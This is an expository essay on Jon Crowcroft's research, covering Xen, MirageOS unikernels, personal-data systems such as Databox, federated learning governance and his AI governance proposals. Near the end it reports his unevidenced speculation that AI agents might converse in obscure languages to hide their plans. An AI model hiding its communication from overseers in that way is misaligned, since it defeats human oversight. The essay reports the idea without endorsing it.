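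His account of how Xen began is also only partly right. In a 2020 essay on re-decentralisation, Crowcroft and colleagues wrote that Xen was originally a way to share the computing power of people's home PCs. They compared it with SETI@Home, which used volunteers' idle computers to search for signals from extraterrestrial life. The 2005 article makes the same comparison and expresses the hope of including machines "from common desktops to high-end servers". But the 1999 proposal was for servers at "strategic locations throughout the Internet", and the 2003 paper puts them at Internet providers and exchanges, where networks meet. Home computers were probably part of the vision by 2005. The earlier documents are better evidence of the original aim, and they describe something closer to the cloud services that later made Xen successful.

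### Unikernels

Hypervisors made renting a server easy, but each virtual machine still carried a complete operating system. A rented machine that only answers web requests doesn't need printer drivers or separate user accounts, yet it has to store, start and update them. Any unused part may also contain a security hole. *Unikernels*, a 2013 paper by Madhavapeddy, Mortier and colleagues, proposed leaving the unused parts out.

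A unikernel is an application compiled with only the operating-system functions it needs into one small virtual machine image. Their system, MirageOS, builds one in these steps:

1. The programmer writes the application in OCaml, a language that rules out many common memory errors.
2. Functions that normally belong to the operating system, such as TCP or file storage, come as OCaml libraries, and the programmer chooses the ones the application uses.
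3. The compiler combines the application, its settings and those libraries, and drops any code that the application cannot reach.
4. The result starts directly on Xen, with no operating system in between, and the hypervisor can then block any attempt to add new code to it.

Operating systems built as libraries were an old idea, which had failed largely because each one needed its own drivers for hundreds of kinds of disk and network card. Xen removed that obstacle by presenting the same simple virtual disk and network card on every machine, so MirageOS needs only one driver for each.

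A MirageOS server for DNS, the Internet's directory of names and addresses, took up about 200 kilobytes, while a conventional Linux system for the same job takes hundreds of megabytes. Unikernels could start in under 50 milliseconds, fast enough to create one when a request arrives. The DNS server answered about 75,000 to 80,000 queries per second, compared with about 55,000 for BIND, the most widely used DNS software, on Linux. Part of that speed came from reusing stored answers, which is not specific to unikernels, so the size and start-up time are better evidence for the design.

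Crowcroft was the last of nine authors on the unikernel paper, a place that often goes to a senior member of a research group, and Anil Madhavapeddy was the first. This order doesn't show that Crowcroft was the main designer. His bibliography shows that he was involved earlier, as he wrote a paper on efficient cloud computing with Madhavapeddy, Mortier and Hand in 2010. His part in unikernels is therefore better documented than his part in Xen, which he wrote about, though he did not co-write the paper that introduced it.

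Unikernels make a lot of work for programmers. A set of lecture slides, also called *Unikernels*, lists the main drawbacks. Programmers have to rewrite the whole application for a system like MirageOS. Other unikernels can run existing programs once they have been recompiled, but not programs that work by making copies of themselves, as many Unix programs do. Debugging is hard because the usual tools run on the operating system that a unikernel leaves out.

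One solution is to bring back some of the operating system. *Unikernels as Processes* (2018) describes running a unikernel as an ordinary Linux program that can make only a short list of approved requests to the operating system. This approach gave protection similar to a virtual machine's, ran faster, and let programmers use standard debugging tools. It also weakens the original case for running unikernels directly on a hypervisor.

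MirageOS is still in active development, though it depends on a fairly small community. In January 2026 an update to a widely used OCaml library broke every MirageOS build except those for Unix. Mehnert (2026) warned the other developers in *HEADSUP* and proposed temporarily excluding the new version. On 8 May the project released version 4.11.0, which has an optional new TCP implementation and configures the network automatically by default (MirageOS, 2026). MirageOS already ran on several hypervisors besides Xen, and it now also runs on Unikraft, another unikernel system, according to *MirageOS on Unikraft*.

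The project originally aimed to let people run as many Internet services as possible for themselves and keep control of their data, according to the Xen Project's *MirageOS Announces Latest Release v4.0, dedicated to Lars Kurth* (2022). A mail server small enough to run cheaply at home would be a practical alternative to having a large company handle one's email, if ordinary people could install it.

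## How did he move from networks to data governance and AI?

### Human-Data Interaction

A home mail server keeps a person's messages away from large companies, but shops, banks and advertisers still collect records about that person. In the 2010s Crowcroft worked with Richard Mortier, Hamed Haddadi and others on what people should be able to do about those records.

In *Human-Data Interaction*, Mortier, Haddadi and colleagues (2014) proposed a field of study built on the principles of legibility, agency and negotiability. Crowcroft was the last of the five authors. Suppose a supermarket guesses from a woman's loyalty card that she has diabetes, and sells the guess to an insurer. Legibility means she can find out about the guess and understand how the supermarket reached it. Agency means she can act on it, for example by explaining that she shops for her diabetic father, or by leaving the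 scheme. Negotiability means she can revisit her decision when things change, for instance if she moves to a country with different laws.

Legibility requires more than transparency. Few customers could read the supermarket's code, and the company would probably refuse to publish it because it is valuable. Mortier and colleagues suggested a regular "data statement", like a bank statement, showing who had used a person's data and how. They did not expect people to supervise their data all day. They cited a survey in which 94% of 1,464 British consumers thought they should be able to control the information that organisations collect about them. But they also cited evidence that people tend to worry about privacy only after somebody has violated it, so the survey is a poor guide to how many would use such controls.

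### Databox

Haddadi, Howard and colleagues (2015), in *Personal Data*, described a way to put the three principles into practice. Their Databox would bring a person's data together under that person's control, with at least part of the system on a physical machine such as a home hub. Companies would query the data there instead of taking a copy. An energy supplier, for example, could run a small program on the box to work out a household's average evening use. The program would return only the average, the box would log the request, and the owner could withdraw permission later. If the company had its own copy, withdrawing permission would achieve much less, because the owner would have to trust the company to delete it.

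Even averages can reveal an individual's data. If four housemates use an average of 5 kilowatt-hours a day, and the three besides Tom average 4, then Tom uses 8. Haddadi and colleagues named repeated queries as one of the risks a Databox would have to guard against.

Haddadi and colleagues were frank about the other obstacles. The box has to be reachable from anywhere and survive a power cut. People have to want it, pay for it and understand its settings. One of them tried to gather his or her own data, and even a partial collection came to over 55 gigabytes in a jumble of formats, some of it more than ten years old. Much personal data also concerns other people. For example, Google still gets messages from someone who avoids Gmail if their friends use it. Earlier attempts at such systems had not really succeeded, and they suspected that many people would see no need for one until a data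 breach harmed them.

Crowcroft was the fourth of six authors on that paper, and he did not hold the main Databox grant, which funded Haddadi, Mortier and Derek McAuley, according to the acknowledgements in *Valorising the IoT Databox* (2016). His funding came partly from a related project, the Hub-of-All-Things, which studied markets for personal data. In 2020 Crowcroft and colleagues reported that the BBC had adopted Databox for work on viewing statistics, and that the Hub-of-All-Things had led to a company called Dataswift. Crowcroft now lists the company, as "Dataswyft", among the technical advisory boards he sits on, so he is not a neutral judge of it. He also advises Matrix, which he regularly cites as an example of a decentralised service.

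### The Alan Turing Institute

Crowcroft came to AI late. In *Ten Years of Turing*, the slides for a talk, Crowcroft (2025) recalled that he first heard about plans for the Turing Institute in July 2014 and "knew nearly zero about AI" when he started there. He spent his first year reading. He chaired the programme committee, an early version of the institute's scientific executive, and part of the committee's job was to map the research that the member universities could offer.

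Crowcroft left the post of chair in 2018, according to the CV published by the University of Cambridge, though Wikipedia still lists him as chair. His next title was researcher-at-large, and his 2025 slides list a later role as adviser to the institute's executive. His Cambridge department profile still listed him as researcher-at-large in August 2026, so he was probably still attached to the institute in late 2026, in one or both roles.

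In *Turing Fellows Research Project Stories*, a talk for the University of Bristol, Crowcroft (2020) described two of his projects. The first, Maru, was about running AI inside secure enclaves. Encryption protects data on a disk or in transit, but a computer normally has to decrypt data before working on it, and whoever controls the machine can then read it. An enclave is a part of the processor and memory that even the operating system cannot read. Maru's partners were Imperial College and Intel, and Britain's National Cyber Security Centre used the code. Crowcroft called the project an "intellectual success" and a "partial failure", because of Spectre and Meltdown, two families of processor flaws that let one program infer another's secrets. In 2020 he and his co-authors still recommended enclaves as one of several layers of defence, but acknowledged that attackers often break them.

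The second project, funded by the Gates Foundation, studied how to make digital identity systems trustworthy. During the pandemic, its researchers shifted some of their work to privacy in contact-tracing apps and ideas for immunity certificates.

At the same time, he sat on the Royal Society's groups on privacy-enhancing technologies and explainable AI, though its list of his committees does not show what he contributed. The subjects fit his earlier interests, since explaining an AI system's decision to the person it affects is a form of legibility. Privacy-enhancing technologies include homomorphic encryption, which lets a computer calculate with encrypted data, and secure multi-party computation, which lets several organisations calculate a joint result without showing each other their figures. Crowcroft and colleagues later called such methods "good band-aids". They make it safer to gather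 data in one place, but they do not stop it from being gathered there.

By the end of 2025 Crowcroft was critical of how the government had set up and funded the Turing Institute. He thought it should have had its own computers, long-term money and less interference from ministers and officials. He also said that Edinburgh had lost the chance to build the first large language model a decade earlier because of the cost of storing a few terabytes of text. He made this claim in one line on a slide and gave no evidence, so it is best treated as an anecdote. In two other lines he called the growth of data centres "environmentally unacceptable" and autonomous weapons "unethical", but didn't argue for either view.

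### Re-decentralisation

Databox was about one person's data. In their 2020 manifesto, Crowcroft and colleagues argued more broadly for re-decentralisation, which means moving data, computing and control from a few large services back to many independent holders. Companies that hold a lot of data can charge rent for it instead of making anything new, so wealth becomes concentrated as well. The manifesto uses the example of renting shoes. A shop that sells a pair has no further business with the customer, but a rental company might keep watching how she walks and send her advertisements about it.

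The authors thought the necessary tools already existed. They pointed to Guifi, a network that its users build and run together, and Mastodon, a social network that runs on many independent servers. They also promised shorter delays, lower energy use and more privacy, but gave no measurements. The energy claim is the most doubtful, because large data centres can keep machines busy by sharing them among many customers, while a home server sits idle for most of the day.

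Four years later, Crowcroft (2024) put more weight on security in *Campaign for Re-Decentralization*. He said that because everyone depends on the same few systems, the digital world has "a gene pool size of 1", and a single serious flaw could bring it all down. In October 2025 he cited ransomware attacks on the Co-op and Jaguar Land Rover as evidence that central systems are vulnerable. He claimed only that decentralised ones "might be less vulnerable". That caution is sensible, because thousands of badly maintained home servers would also be vulnerable to attack.

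The manifesto lists four difficulties. The first is availability, because home connections are slow at sending data and can fail for hours. The usual remedy is to keep copies in several places. Crowcroft's 2024 slides set a target of "10 9s", or 99.99999999% availability, which allows about three milliseconds of downtime a year. If each home computer works 99% of the time and they fail independently, the chance that all five computers holding copies are down at once is 0.01<sup>5</sup>, or one in ten billion, so reading the data just meets the target. Changing the data is harder, because a common way to keep copies consistent requires a majority of them to agree. The chance that three or more of the five are down is about one in 100,000, which amounts to about five minutes of downtime a year. Neighbouring homes also lose power together, which makes both figures worse.

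Incentives are a problem because people can use a shared system without contributing to it. BitTorrent, a file-sharing system, deals with this by favouring users who also upload. Developers also have a reason to prefer the cloud, because a new service can grow much faster there. Integrity is difficult too. Rivals once flooded file-sharing networks with fake files, which are hard to catch without a central authority to say which files are real.

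Identity may be the hardest of the four. One attacker can open thousands of accounts and pose as a crowd. The manifesto favours systems that prove a single fact, such as that a customer is over 21, and reveal nothing else. But somebody has to vouch for the fact, and somebody else has to vouch for them. It asks whether this circularity is a "showstopper" and leaves the question open. Crowcroft has since pointed to *Trustchain* (2023), a design for digital credentials that prioritises sharing individual facts over whole identities. In his view, it reduces how much people must take on trust but needs a new way to prove when a record was made.

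### Why federated learning is not decentralised

Developers normally train an AI model on data they have gathered in one place. In federated learning, the raw data stays on the devices that hold it. A central server sends the model to many devices, each device trains it on its own data and returns only its changes to the model, and the server averages the changes and starts another round. According to the manifesto, anyone who intercepts the changes may still be able to recover some of the data.

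In *Some Challenges of Scaling Federated Learning*, an undated talk abstract, Crowcroft gave the example of a model of energy use in all British homes, with 35 million sources of data. He said one server could not combine so many contributions. If each home sent 10 megabytes, the server would receive 350 terabytes in every round. About 6,000 regional servers could share the work, each averaging the changes from about 6,000 homes and passing on the result. Averaging those results, weighted by the number of homes, gives the same answer as using one server for everything. But a single company could still own all the servers, choose the model and decide who takes part.

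This example helps explain a blunt line from *Re-decentralization*, a talk at KTH, a technical university in Stockholm, in which Crowcroft (2026) told his audience that "FL is not decentralised". He gives no reasons on the slide, adding only that coordination is hard with or without a centre and that federated platforms will have to decentralise somewhat to grow. He had already used the same words in May 2025, on his slides for *a brief history of governance*.

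Between those two talks, on 24 October 2025, *Governance of (and by) FL* (Crowcroft, 2025) placed federated learning in a fifty-year line of federated systems that includes email, the Internet's directory of names, and routing between networks. Their designers later had to add protection against impostors. Email providers, for example, now check whether a message came from the domain it claims. By analogy, a federated model needs some defence against participants who send false changes. The "by" in the title refers to a more speculative idea, that organisations could use machine learning to work out whom to trust. Crowcroft offered this as a set of questions and had no results to report.

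Evidence from health care suggests he was right to raise the subject. *Building Privacy-and-Security-Focused Federated Learning Infrastructure for Global Multi-Centre Healthcare Research* (2026) cites a review of 89 federated methods, of which 87 had no way to check the identity of the machines taking part. In a second review, only 7 of 39 papers examined governance. *Govern the Model, Not Only the Data* (2026) argues, much as Crowcroft does, that federated learning often benefits from the good reputation that communities earned for the federated web by governing their own servers. Artists' data trusts, for example, have given creators a say over how their work is stored and circulated, but so far not over how models learn from it.

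At KTH, Crowcroft called governance a "wicked problem", meaning one with no agreed definition or final solution. He said that the largest cloud companies are bigger than the countries and regulators that are supposed to control them, and that most people lack the expertise to judge what those companies do. He proposed starting small, with a system for volunteers to record wildlife, where there is little profit motive to distort the experiment.

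### Three proposals for governing AI

Crowcroft had already written about AI as a whole in *Towards International Governance of AI?*, an undated essay with Hazem Danny Nakib that was online by April 2024. They were tired of conferences, summits and reports on risk, wanted something "a tad more radical", and made three suggestions.

The first is a tax on the capital value of AI. Companies train their models on text and pictures that the public made. The essay compares this to landowners fencing off common land and then charging farmers to graze their cattle on it. A tax like the wealth tax that the economist Thomas Piketty proposed would return part of the value to everyone, as money, free services or a public version of the model. Crowcroft's position had changed since the 2020 manifesto, in which he and his co-authors distanced themselves from Piketty and asked only for "a modest push-back".

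The weak point is how to set the tax. Companies keep some of their training data secret, so Crowcroft and Nakib proposed measuring the entropy, or unpredictability, of a model's output. If each possible symbol has probability *p*, the entropy in bits per symbol is −Σ *p* log<sub>2</sub> *p*.

A machine that types at random from 27 symbols, the letters and the space, would produce text with an entropy of log<sub>2</sub> 27, or about 4.75 bits a character. English has only about 1 bit a character, because readers can often guess the next letter. Random text would therefore be taxed nearly five times as heavily as useful English text of the same length, and a page of nothing but the letter A would not be taxed at all. Companies could also reduce their tax by making their models' output more predictable.

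Crowcroft and Nakib also wanted to measure how "instructive" the output is over time. Instructiveness is closer to what matters, but entropy does not measure it. "Take nine tablets" may well score higher than "take two tablets" only because it is rarer. A government could still levy the tax without using entropy, for example by basing it on a company's market value.

The second suggestion, "AI Village", is a virtual country where AIs would govern themselves. They might write a constitution, and would need visas to visit the human world, including to see "family and friends". The tone is playful, but Crowcroft and Nakib seriously wanted people to consider treating AIs as moral creatures. They did not discuss who would own the computers that the country runs on, although the owner could switch it off.

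"AI Home", the third, is closest to Crowcroft's earlier work. Everyone would have a personal AI, set its rules and values, and be "fully and entirely responsible" for it. Like Databox, this gives individuals control, and it would let different cultures have different rules. But it is hard to hold people responsible for something they cannot understand. At KTH two years later, Crowcroft predicted that as AIs become more independent, even their owners "will cease to comprehend". He added a smiley to the prediction, but the worry seems real.

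### Asilomar and accidental innovation

In February 1975 about 140 people, mostly biologists, met at Asilomar, a conference centre on the Californian coast, to discuss recombinant DNA, which is made by joining genetic material from different organisms. Scientists had paused some of these experiments the year before. Those at the meeting agreed that most could resume, with precautions to match the danger, and that a few should not go ahead yet.

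*We need the Asilomar Conference for AI* is a single slide by Crowcroft. It has no date, but it links to a paper from March 2026 and was online by 10 July. He compared AI to recombinant DNA and wrote that "this stuff is too dangerous to let loose". He jokingly linked to the Butlerian Jihad, the war against thinking machines in the *Dune* novels, as a remedy, then suggested research on human-centred AI instead. "Dumbing Down Doctors" and "Bad Vibes in the Dark Web" are his headings for two papers by other people.

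The slide leaves out who should attend such a conference and what they should decide. In their essay, Crowcroft and Nakib had called recombinant DNA the closest precedent for AI. But they had also mocked the habit of holding more conferences, and had pointed out that everyone might use AI, unlike earlier technologies. The 1975 pause held partly because only a few laboratories could do the experiments. AI researchers have already met at Asilomar more than once, and their 2017 meeting produced a list of principles but no pause.

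In *Accidental Innovation*, a lighter post published on his blog, *A True History of the Internet*, on 25 November 2026, Crowcroft wrote that text messaging grew out of spare room in the signals that set up a phone call. He saw a similar origin for AI. People put books, music and computer code online for others to use, and companies later found that they could train models on it with "almost trivial" brute force. This is a fair account of where the data came from, but it leaves out the later stages of training, in which developers reward a model for good answers. He also speculated, without offering evidence, that AI agents might be talking to each other in obscure languages to hide their plans, as the US armed forces used Navajo in wartime.

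His more serious point was about "verified vibe coding", in which a programmer describes what a program should do, an AI writes it, and software checks a mathematical proof that the program meets the description. Crowcroft thought this had made things "a bit better". The programmer still has to describe the right thing. If the description of a sorting program requires only that the output be in order, a program that always returns an empty list will pass.
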